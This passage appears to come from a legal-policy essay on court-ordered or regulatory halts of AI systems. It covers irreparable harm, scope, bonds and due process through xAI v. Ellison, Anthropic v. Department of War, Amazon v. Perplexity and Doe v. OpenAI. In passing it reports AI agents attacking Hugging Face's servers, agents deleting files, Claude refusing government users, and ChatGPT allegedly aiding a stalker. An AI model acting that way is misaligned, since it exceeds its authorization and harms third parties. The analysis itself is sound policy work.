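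xAI's figure is ambiguous. If xAI had been blocking 5% of prompts and that share rose by a tenth, it now blocks 5.5%, or one more prompt in every 200. If the share rose by ten percentage points, it blocks one more in every ten. The figure also doesn't separate harmless edits from the fake nudes that the law is meant to stop, and only blocking the harmless edits is a real burden. xAI had a reason to emphasize the burden, because it was asking a judge to block the law. Even so, the figure is better evidence than a general warning about lost innovation, and any operator opposing a halt could produce something similar from its own logs.

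### Imminence and delay

Irreparable harm must also be imminent. The Eighth Circuit requires the harm to be "certain and great" and so imminent that there is a clear and present need for an order. "Certain" sounds stricter than the "likely" harm required in *Winter*, and a judge who took it literally would almost never halt an AI system over a suspected fault. The useful part of the rule is the imminence requirement, which, like the one in the US pesticide statute, excludes harm that would occur only after the review.

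A party that waits before asking for an order weakens its claim to urgency. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had shared an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris without saying it was a parody, challenged a state ban on deepfakes intended to influence elections. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) recounts that she had voted for the law and waited 16 months after it passed before asking for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction but left open whether she could win a final one. It also observed that the case could probably have moved towards a decision in the year the plaintiffs had spent on the appeal.

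Delay can count against a party seeking an injunction for two reasons. It may be evidence that the harm isn't serious, since people seldom put up with serious harm for 16 months without complaint. It is also unfair to the opponent and the judge, who then have only a few days to deal with a complicated case. For an AI halt, both reasons depend on when the party learned of the fault. An evaluator who spends three weeks reproducing a result and gives the operator a chance to fix the fault hasn't been idle.

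Neither reason works well when the harm falls on other people. A regulator that ignores an incident report for three months has performed badly, but the agent is just as dangerous to the people it might hurt. If California's lawsuit against OpenAI included a request for an interim halt, the company could point out that the state sued four months after the Hugging Face attack. The state could reply that it had spent some of that time trying to get records from OpenAI.

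### xAI v. Ellison

The outcome of the Minnesota nudification case depended largely on delay. The state's law makes it illegal to let people use a tool that adds an "intimate part" to an identifiable person's picture, if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can also sue. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the law in 2026. The governor signed it on May 7, and it was due to take effect on August 1.

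xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits images, sued Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, on July 27. The company accepted that Minnesota had a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent, but argued that the law violated the First Amendment by banning much more than that. The definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. According to Gizmodo, xAI said it could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. If users made 100,000 illegal images, the company calculated, the penalties would come to $50 billion (TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* reports the figure).

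xAI asked a court to block a law that restricted its AI system, so it had to show irreparable harm, as an operator would if it asked a court to stay a regulator's order halting its system.

#### Two refusals

xAI asked for a temporary restraining order on July 29. Two days later, Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, refused, writing that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". Donovan Frank, the federal trial judge, did schedule a hearing on a preliminary injunction within three weeks.

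On September 4, the judge again refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban for xAI. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that xAI's failure to act sooner "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. Ticong adds that the judge thought xAI hadn't shown it was likely to lose money or users soon. By then the company had changed Grok in Minnesota, which presumably made fines less likely.

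The ruling didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The error-cost formula multiplies xAI's chance of winning by its irreparable loss, so a judge can skip that question only if the loss is close to zero, when even a very strong case would make little difference. The decision therefore had to depend almost entirely on the finding about irreparable harm.

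xAI clearly could have sued sooner. Minnesota had also banned prediction markets from August 1, and opponents of that ban filed three lawsuits by June 3, early enough for a ruling in July. But xAI couldn't face penalties under the nudification law until August, so its waiting until July is weak evidence of how much the law would hurt it afterwards. Franson's delay is much more revealing, because she had lived under the threat of prosecution for over a year. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's preliminary injunction coverage, also found the judge's inference odd, given the size of the penalties and how common late challenges to new laws are.

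Minnesota's argument about money was also weak. The state argued in its brief that xAI's losses were "readily compensable with damages", but its immunity would probably have prevented xAI from collecting any. The better argument was that xAI had offered almost no evidence of how large the losses were.

#### One sentence from the Eighth Circuit

Frank also refused to block the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted the injunction he had refused. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Carmenaty, 2026, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*).

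Nobody outside the court can tell whether the judges thought that xAI would probably win on free speech, that it couldn't recover its losses from the state, or that three months wasn't a long delay. The order therefore gives the next judge very little to apply, and it doesn't establish that the Eighth Circuit has softened the delay rule it used against Franson in February.

xAI had also told the appeals court that Grok had "rigorous protections" against making fake nudes, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. This helps both sides. If the protections work, pausing the law puts fewer people at risk, but obeying it should also cost xAI less. If they don't work, people will make images during the appeal that no later ruling can erase. A court that chooses to run that risk ought to explain why, if only so that the state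 knows what evidence might change its mind.

### Why "preserve the status quo" settles little

Courts often describe a preliminary injunction as a way to preserve the status quo. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Albence*, Bibas (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the balance of equities ordinarily "strongly favors" preserving it. As Lannetti discusses in *The "Test"—or Lack Thereof—for Issuance of Virginia Temporary Injunctions*, courts disagree about whether preserving the status quo is only a goal or also requires a party asking for change to prove more.

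For AI, the harder problem is deciding what the status quo is. In March 2026, Seth Brunell, a ChatGPT user, asked a Vermont court to stop OpenAI from updating its software. He believed that the existing version contained four autonomous entities and that the update would harm or destroy them. To him, the status quo was the version then running. OpenAI could have replied that the status quo was its practice of regularly updating its product, and that Brunell was asking the court to change it.

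Both descriptions are accurate, and the Vermont Superior Court didn't try to choose between them in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026). Judge Daniel Richardson refused the emergency order because Brunell had no standing to sue for the entities, and because the only harm he claimed for himself appeared to be lost income, which money could repair. Richardson offered to hold a hearing once Brunell had formally notified OpenAI of the lawsuit.

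The status quo would be similarly ambiguous if a company updated an agent and the new version started deleting files. It might mean using the new version, the old version or no agent at all. Freezing the software could also preserve a security flaw that the next update would fix.

In Minnesota, the status quo changed when the ban took effect. In July, Frank asked the two sides to agree on a way to maintain the status quo while he considered the case, but they couldn't. Blocking the law on July 31, before the ban was in force, would have preserved the status quo, and Frank refused to do it. The Eighth Circuit blocked the ban on October 2, after it had been in force for two months. Neither ruling preserved the status quo, though both may be defensible.

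It is more useful to ask which choice is reversible. OpenAI could keep a copy of an old model and restore it after a hearing, so an order to save the copy would protect nearly as much as an order to stop the update, with much less burden on the company. But restoring an old version of the software cannot undo the publication of a fake nude.

### Who speaks for everyone else

Many of the people with the most to lose from either decision aren't parties to the case. Under *Winter*, the plaintiff must show irreparable harm to itself, so a judge normally has to consider harm to non-parties under the public interest, and someone still has to present evidence of that harm.

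In Minnesota, the attorney general spoke for the people in the images. The state also argued that it suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks one of its laws, an idea that Chief Justice Roberts endorsed in 2012. A judge should be careful about adding these two harms together. The law exists to protect those people, so counting both their injuries and the state's interest in preventing them comes close to counting the same injuries twice.

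xAI wanted to speak for its users, and the state objected that the company's interests were opposed to theirs, because xAI bans and even sues people who make fake nudes. That is true of those users. But the speech at stake belongs mostly to people who want to make satire or edit their own swimwear photos, and xAI has every reason to defend them. Courts sometimes let a company raise its customers' free speech rights for this reason. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which has no product to sell, may be a more credible voice for them. It supported an earlier version of the bill in February and turned against the final one, as Techdirt notes, because it thought the final version struck the wrong balance between free speech and help for victims.

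The judge rejected Brunell's claim to represent the four entities because Brunell had no legal relationship with them and, not being a lawyer, couldn't bring claims for anyone else. The judge did not decide whether the entities existed.

Brooks would let judges consider the public interest at the interim stage only if they could also consider it after a full hearing. In the xAI case, this would exclude the near-unanimous vote, because a popular law can still violate the Constitution. Judges could still consider the injuries to the people in the images, because a court deciding a free speech claim has to consider what the law is trying to prevent.

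When a company reviews its own agent, third parties and customers who depend on the agent may have nobody to represent them. The company could ask one person to find out which customers have no substitute for the agent, and another, who doesn't report to the sales department, to find out which third parties the agent could hurt.

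## Setting the scope, length, security and review of a halt

Someone who has weighed the harms and chosen to halt an AI system must still decide how much stops, how long the halt lasts, who pays if it proves wrongful, and how the operator can challenge it. Good terms reduce the harm from a mistake. A three-day halt of one feature does much less harm than an open-ended halt of a whole model, so weaker evidence can justify it.

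### How much to stop

| What the order restricts | Example | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | Editing photos of real people | The harm comes from that feature | Users get the same result another way |
| An agent's permissions | No running code on outside servers | The agent can't do the damage without that permission | The agent finds a way around the limit |
| One class of users | No access for new accounts | The danger depends on who uses the system | People lie about who they are |
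| One region | No access in Minnesota | The harm or the law is local | Users hide their location |
| The whole model | Every product built on it | Nobody knows the cause, or most uses are dangerous | People with safe uses lose it too |

US courts start from the Supreme Court's rule in *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979) that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

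The Court applied similar reasoning in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Growers of conventional alfalfa feared that a genetically engineered variety would contaminate their crops, and a trial judge stopped almost all new planting of it nationwide until the Department of Agriculture finished an environmental study. The Supreme Court reversed because the judge had barred the department in advance from allowing planting even in places far from any conventional alfalfa, where it would pose little risk to the growers who sued. Likewise, if a coding agent has deleted files only when it could change live systems, the operator can remove that permission and let the agent keep suggesting code for people to check.

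The rule also limits whom an order protects. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone rather than only the plaintiffs. If an agent keeps attacking a company's servers, the company might therefore get an order that keeps the agent off its own servers but not off anyone else's. A court can still issue a wider order if nothing narrower would protect the plaintiff. The Court gave the example of a person who plays loud music at night and can't turn it down for the neighbor who sued without turning it down for the other neighbors too. A fault inside a model may be similar, because the operator may be unable to fix it for one customer without fixing it for all of them.

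Rule 65 also requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must or must not do. "Stop unsafe deployment" would be too vague, but "the agent may not connect to computers outside the customer's own network" would probably be specific enough. The order binds the operator, its staff, and anyone with notice of it who acts in concert with them. This could include a cloud company that hosts the model.

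A narrow order is safe only if the decision-maker knows what causes the harm and can rely on the restriction to hold. In the first days after an incident, neither may be true. For example, OpenAI's first fix for its hacking tests failed within two days of the restart. It makes sense to begin with a wide but very short halt, then narrow it as investigators rule out causes. The operator knows its system best, so it should have to propose the narrower restriction and show that it works.

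### How long to stop it

Federal courts already work in two stages. They can issue an emergency temporary restraining order for up to 14 days, and then a preliminary injunction after a hearing. A judge can't avoid the second stage by repeatedly renewing the first. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court treated a restraining order that had outlasted its limit as a preliminary injunction, so the defendant could appeal.

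Two weeks is often enough to find out whether the harm from an AI incident is continuing and whether a narrower restriction would prevent it, which is most of what a judge needs to know before replacing the emergency order. Understanding the incident may take longer, since METR's work on the Hugging Face attack took almost three weeks.

The longer order should have an expiry date, as Bray recommends, so that anyone who wants more time has to explain what reviewers have learned. Either side might still delay the review. An operator facing a six-week halt might wait until week five to hand over its logs, then insist on the deadline, while a regulator that can renew the halt easily has little reason to hurry. One remedy is to state in advance that each day the operator delays extends the halt by a day, but the regulator's delays do not extend it.

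If a halt has stated conditions, the operator can end it early by meeting them. Each condition should be something the operator can do and someone else can check. OpenAI's promise to resume training once it was "confident" in its safeguards doesn't meet the second requirement.

Suppose instead that a halt ends once an agent completes 500 realistic tasks, written by outside evaluators, without wrongly deleting a file. An agent that makes this mistake on 1 task in 100 has less than a 1% chance of passing, but one that makes it on 1 task in 1,000 has about a 61% chance. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for draft emails but not for hospital records, so the number of tasks has to depend on how much harm a wrong deletion would cause. These probabilities hold only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as at work.

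### Who pays if the halt was a mistake

Under Rule 65(c), a judge can issue a preliminary injunction or a temporary restraining order only if the party asking for it gives security. The security, usually a bond, must be in an amount the judge considers proper to cover the costs and damages of anyone the order wrongfully restrains.

The bond amount normally caps what the defendant can recover for a mistaken injunction. The Supreme Court observed in *W.R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983) that a party injured by such an injunction has no action for damages without a bond. If a halt costs an operator $12 million and the judge sets the bond at $100,000, the operator will probably be $11.9 million worse off even after winning the case.

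English courts instead rely on an *undertaking in damages*, a promise by the party seeking the injunction to pay for any loss that the court later decides the applicant should compensate. The promise usually has no cap, so it protects the operator better than a small bond if the applicant is rich, but worse if the applicant has no money. A judge who doubts that the applicant could pay can require a deposit or a bank guarantee.

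Governments are usually exempt from giving security. Rule 65(c) excuses the United States, its officers and its agencies. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (1975), a dispute over the prices of Librium and Valium, the House of Lords held that the British government normally doesn't have to give an undertaking when it asks a court to enforce the law. An agency acts for the public, and it might not act at all if it had to pay for every mistake. Until 1988, by contrast, US pesticide law generally required the EPA to compensate owners of pesticides that it suspended and then canceled, even if the ban was justified. These payments made bans expensive for the agency, and Congress cut them back.

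The exemption means an operator bears most of the cost of a regulator's mistake. That is a good reason to give the operator other protection, such as a fast hearing and an early expiry date for the halt.

#### Letting people act if they will pay for errors

Brooks and Schwartz proposed a bond rule that would rely much more on payment. Any plaintiff with a claim could buy an injunction by covering the defendant's damages. Because plaintiffs would have to pay for their own errors, they would have a reason to weigh the harms carefully themselves.

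Suppose a payment company fears that another firm's AI agent will damage its systems during a six-week review. A faulty agent would do $30 million of damage. The agent's operator could pay only $5 million in compensation, leaving the company $25 million short. A halt would cost the operator $12 million, so the company must post a bond for that amount and loses it if the agent turns out to be safe.

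| Chance that the agent is faulty | Company's expected loss without a halt | Company's expected payment on the bond | Does it ask for a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $12.5 million | $6 million | Yes |
| 20% | $5 million | $9.6 million | No |

The error-cost formula gives the same results with H at 25 and C at 12. But here the judge has to estimate only the operator's losses, and the company estimates everything else with its own money at stake.

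This works because one company would suffer all the harm and can afford the bond. If the agent instead threatened a million strangers with an unrecoverable loss of $25 each, the total loss would be the same, but none of them would post a $12 million bond to prevent it.

The same principle could apply in reverse: an operator could keep its agent running if it promised to pay for any damage. At a 50% chance of a fault, an operator that could pay in full would expect to pay $15 million in damages. Stopping the agent would lose it only $12 million, so it would stop. An operator that could never pay more than $5 million would expect to pay only $2.5 million, so it would keep the agent running. It would do so even if it knew the agent was faulty, because $5 million is still less than the loss from stopping.

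Requiring cash or insurance for the full $30 million upfront would remove that incentive, though few small operators could raise that much. The requirement also wouldn't help if the harm were a death or a leaked diagnosis, which no payment can undo. Paying for errors is therefore a reasonable basis for a halt only when the harm is financial and falls on a few identifiable parties.

### Acting first and hearing the operator afterwards

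When a US agency orders a halt itself, Rule 65 doesn't apply, but the operator still has a constitutional right to due process. Courts usually apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits before holding a hearing. They weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
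- the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, partly because such cases depended mostly on doctors' written reports and he could recover the missed payments later. An AI operator could argue that its case differs on both points, since the evidence is less routine and the operator may never recover its losses.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) is closer to an emergency halt. A grand jury indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the agency suspended him without a hearing. He was entitled to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, and to a decision within another 60 days. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the suspension, holding that an agency can act before a hearing if it has an important interest and substantial assurance that the action isn't baseless. The indictment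 provided that assurance because the grand jury, an independent body, had found probable cause.

An AI regulator has no grand jury, so it needs another independent reason to believe the danger is real. Either a test result that outsiders have reproduced or the operator's own incident report might be enough.

The 90 days in *Mallen* are harder to justify for AI, because they would take up a quarter of the life of a model that customers use for a year. The Court said an acceptable delay depends on the harm it causes, the government's reason for it and the likelihood that the first decision was wrong. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) also supports an operator's case for a faster hearing. New York could suspend a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test, without hearing him first. But it had to offer a prompt hearing afterwards, because otherwise he could serve the whole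 suspension before anyone considered his side.

An operator that challenges the halt in court can also ask for a stay under *Nken*. The court considers whether the operator is likely to succeed, whether it would suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The last two factors merge when the government is the opposing party. A stay is never automatic, so the halt normally continues unless the operator meets this test.

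Judges sometimes delay their own orders for a few days so that the losing side can appeal. The delay is mostly harmless in a dispute about money, but if an AI agent is attacking other companies' servers, delaying the halt lets the attacks continue.

### The lock-in effect

Whoever makes the first decision may be reluctant to reverse it. Bray and Cogdill both expect this of judges. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, argues that courts should consider this danger when choosing their test. Lynch favors a flexible test that requires only "serious questions" on the merits, so that the judge has less of a prediction to defend at trial.

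The evidence for lock-in comes mainly from psychology. In an experiment by Barry Staw (1976), business students either chose which of two company divisions should receive research money or inherited someone else's choice. They then learned how that division had performed and had another $20 million to allocate. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

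Unlike students spending imaginary money, judges have to give reasons, and they hear from a lawyer whose job is to point out their mistakes. Court records can't easily settle the question, because a judge who rules the same way twice may have been right both times. A better study would compare cases in which one judge made both decisions with similar cases in which a second judge took over. Lynch (2023), in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, also has other reasons to prefer a flexible test, and attributes the trend towards rigid tests to the Supreme Court's hostility to certain rights, including some that protect the environment.

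Lock-in could affect a refusal to halt as much as a halt, and precautions against it take so little effort that fairly weak evidence is enough to justify them. A company can have different people run the final review, and can announce a halt as a response to an open question rather than a finding that the system is unsafe.

### Anthropic v. Department of War

Officials can also use an emergency power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic accused the government of this in *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the accusation. The government was excluding a supplier rather than pausing an AI system for a safety review, but the courts had to consider the same questions of scope, evidence and notice.

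US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In fall 2025, the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

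Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some of them up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic received notice on March 4 but didn't see the written determination under one of the statutes until March 19, according to its brief filed in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, so it brought two cases.

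#### The interim rulings

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) quotes her as saying that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude". She thought the measures appeared designed to punish Anthropic, which would be illegal retaliation for its speech.

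The Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) returned the government to its position on February 27 and left the department free to stop using Claude by any lawful means. Judge Lin delayed the order for seven days and required a compliance report by April 6. She set Anthropic's bond at $100, which would have covered almost none of the government's losses if the injunction had proved wrongful. But those losses were likely to be small, since the order didn't require anyone to buy or use Claude.

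The D.C. Circuit refused to stay the other designation on April 8. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court's view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". The court weighed that risk against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, but it agreed to hear the case quickly.

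#### The government's case and Lin's answer

The government had better arguments than its leaders' insulting posts suggest. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Commanders need to know that a tool will work, and nobody can fully inspect a model for hidden changes. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

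Lin's final ruling, on August 27, rejected most of this. A main concern in the department's risk assessment was that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government stopped relying on that concern, and undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The department also tested each new version before using it. The refusals the government cited involved an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the military operation, but its chief executive had told the department that the company had no objection.

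Lin also found signs that safety wasn't the real reason:

- The risk assessment was four pages long and dated from after the two public orders. Its author was the official negotiating with Anthropic.
- The day after the designation, the same official told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.
- The statute required the department to consider less intrusive measures, but nothing in its records discussed any.
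- The government conceded that it had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

She applied *Mathews* to the lack of notice. The department hadn't shown any urgency, and an earlier hearing would have let Anthropic correct the mistake about its access to deployed models. A hearing can prevent errors like this one, which concerned a fact the company could have explained in an afternoon.

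#### The D.C. Circuit's answer

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation. It found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. It also held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

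| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Interim ruling | Blocked the designation | Refused a stay |
| Notice | Required beforehand, because the government showed no urgency | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Reason for the designation | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic | For the government |

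The different statutes explain part of the disagreement. The law in the Washington case covers a wider range of risks and expressly lets the department delay notice in urgent national security cases. That court also considered only an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, while Lin also considered a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors. But the wording of the statutes can't explain why the courts also disagreed about the department's motive and how far judges should defer to the department.

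Lin's approach to motive is more useful for reviewing an emergency halt because it relies on evidence an outsider can check. A ban much wider than the danger and a risk assessment written after the decision are both suspicious. Allowing six more months of use is more ambiguous. It seems odd if Claude might be sabotaged, but removing Claude overnight could have endangered operations that relied on it. Lin's approach also doesn't let a company protect a dangerous system by criticizing the government, because officials can still defeat a retaliation claim by proving that they would have done the same thing anyway.

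The two cases also bear on lock-in. Lin ruled for Anthropic both times, and in August she refused the government even a seven-day delay because it hadn't identified any harm from five months under her injunction. That is reasonable evidence about the injunction's effects, but it is weakened by the fact that the other designation remained in force during those months. Judge Karen Henderson, by contrast, shifted her position. She sat on the panel that refused the stay in April, then dissented in September. The April order had emphasized the balance of harms, so she may have had no prediction about the merits to defend, which is roughly how Lynch hopes a flexible test will work.

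On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also narrow the power to designate companies supply chain risks. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense spending bill would prohibit officials from using that power against a domestic company for declining contract terms.

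## The test applied to real requests to stop AI systems

In 2025 and 2026, a retailer, a stalking victim and a state attorney general each asked a US court to restrict an AI product before trial. The narrowest request mainly concerned one man's account, and the broadest covered every new model OpenAI might develop. Italy's data protection authority had restricted ChatGPT in 2023 without asking a court.

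### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop for its user on sites such as Amazon.com. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser, sends it to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next.

Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if Comet had sent a label showing that an agent was in use, but Perplexity decided not to send one. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its California counterpart and asked for a preliminary injunction.

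Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, after indicating at the hearing that the decision was close. She didn't require Amazon to post a bond. She delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit, which paused it briefly and then stayed it for the whole appeal. The injunction therefore seems never to have taken effect. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated it.

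#### Who entered the store?

Under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally "accessed" its computers without authorization. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) concluded for the panel that Amazon probably couldn't show this. The act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and the Assistant is only a tool. The browser on the customer's machine communicates with Amazon's computers, and Perplexity's servers never do so directly. The customer therefore accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

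Amazon had a reasonable reply, which was that the Assistant navigates the site by itself, on instructions from Perplexity's servers, and so does more than an ordinary browser filling in an address at checkout. The precedents didn't settle the matter. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook with its users' permission, but the court assumed, without discussing the point, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In another, a trial judge found no access by a browser extension that only recorded what users saw, but the Assistant does more than that.

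Smith resolved the doubt in Perplexity's favor because the act is mainly a criminal statute, and courts read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. If Perplexity's access were illegal, its customers might be guilty of helping.

The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as negligence, and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would itself be accessing the site. Amazon can still set rules for shoppers in its terms of service.

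Control matters a great deal for runaway agents. OpenAI itself was running the agents that went to Hugging Face, and no customer had sent them there, so it would struggle to argue, as Perplexity did, that somebody else entered the computers. Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI intended the access, and the Perplexity ruling doesn't help with that.

#### Harm and hardship

Chesney had found irreparable harm because Perplexity would keep doing what Amazon objected to. Smith accepted that this might be enough for a plaintiff who was likely to win. Because Amazon was not likely to win, he looked at its evidence of harm and found it weak. Amazon's witnesses said the Assistant "may not select the best price", delivery method or product, which might put customers off Amazon. But it was unclear whom shoppers would blame for a poor purchase by an agent they had chosen to use.

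Amazon also argued that the Assistant created security risks. According to Perplexity, Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon's. Anyone who wants to halt an agent for safety reasons should expect to be asked whether someone else can reproduce the fault and whether it occurs where the agent works.

Smith's reasoning on the last two factors is less convincing. He held that an injunction would needlessly stop Perplexity from fully operating a product that had cost it large sums to develop, and that the public would lose choice and a "nascent technology". Both conclusions depended on his earlier finding that Perplexity was probably acting lawfully. Chesney, who had predicted the opposite, also relied heavily on the merits, so in both rulings the judge's prediction about the law decided all four factors.

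The merits enter the error-cost formula only once, in p. The formula would also leave out development costs, because Perplexity has spent that money whether or not Comet can shop at Amazon. The relevant loss is the users and revenue that Perplexity would lose during the case and never get back. If this is twice as large as Amazon's irreparable loss from letting the Assistant in, the threshold for p is 67%, and a judge who thinks the case is close should refuse the injunction. If Amazon's loss is twice as large, the threshold is 33% and the same judge should grant it. In March, the right answer therefore depended on comparing the two companies' losses. By August, the appeals court had read the statute in Perplexity's favor, so p was low and the comparison hardly mattered.

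### Doe v. OpenAI

The plaintiff, who sued as Jane Doe, says that ChatGPT fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. According to her lawyers' filing, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), after months of heavy ChatGPT use he believed that he had cured sleep apnea and that she was manipulating him. The filing says he had ChatGPT write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

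In August 2025, OpenAI deactivated the user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. It rejected his appeal, but restored the account the next day and apologized for the inconvenience. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI by name. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action that she could see. His threats grew worse, and in January 2026 police arrested him on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to transfer him there, and he was free by April 8.

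Doe sued the next day and asked for orders that OpenAI:

- cut off his access to ChatGPT and its other products
- make sure he hadn't opened new accounts
- tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT
- warn the police and any other potential victims of threats in his chats
- preserve his chat logs and give them to her.

Doe's main claim was ordinary negligence, so she didn't need an AI statute. California law can hold a company responsible for exposing someone to an unreasonable risk from a third person whose conduct it could foresee. In a separate lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense would be harder to use against Doe, because OpenAI had itself flagged the man in her case and then received a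 report naming his victim.

California's test also helped Doe. A judge there weighs the plaintiff's chance of success against the harm to each side on a sliding scale, and Doe needed only a reasonable probability of winning. Her lawyers cited *Robbins v. Superior Court* (1985), which holds that a judge must grant an injunction if refusing it would greatly harm the plaintiff and granting it would barely harm the defendant.

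On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a May 6 hearing and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The article doesn't mention the warnings to other people that Doe had asked for.

#### The man who wasn't there

Doe's lawyers wrote that "the cost of complying with a TRO is zero". That is nearly true for OpenAI, which routinely suspends accounts, but it leaves out the effect on the man who would lose access. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) points out that her application never discussed his freedom to use ChatGPT to create speech. OpenAI raised this at the hearing, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders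 off social media.

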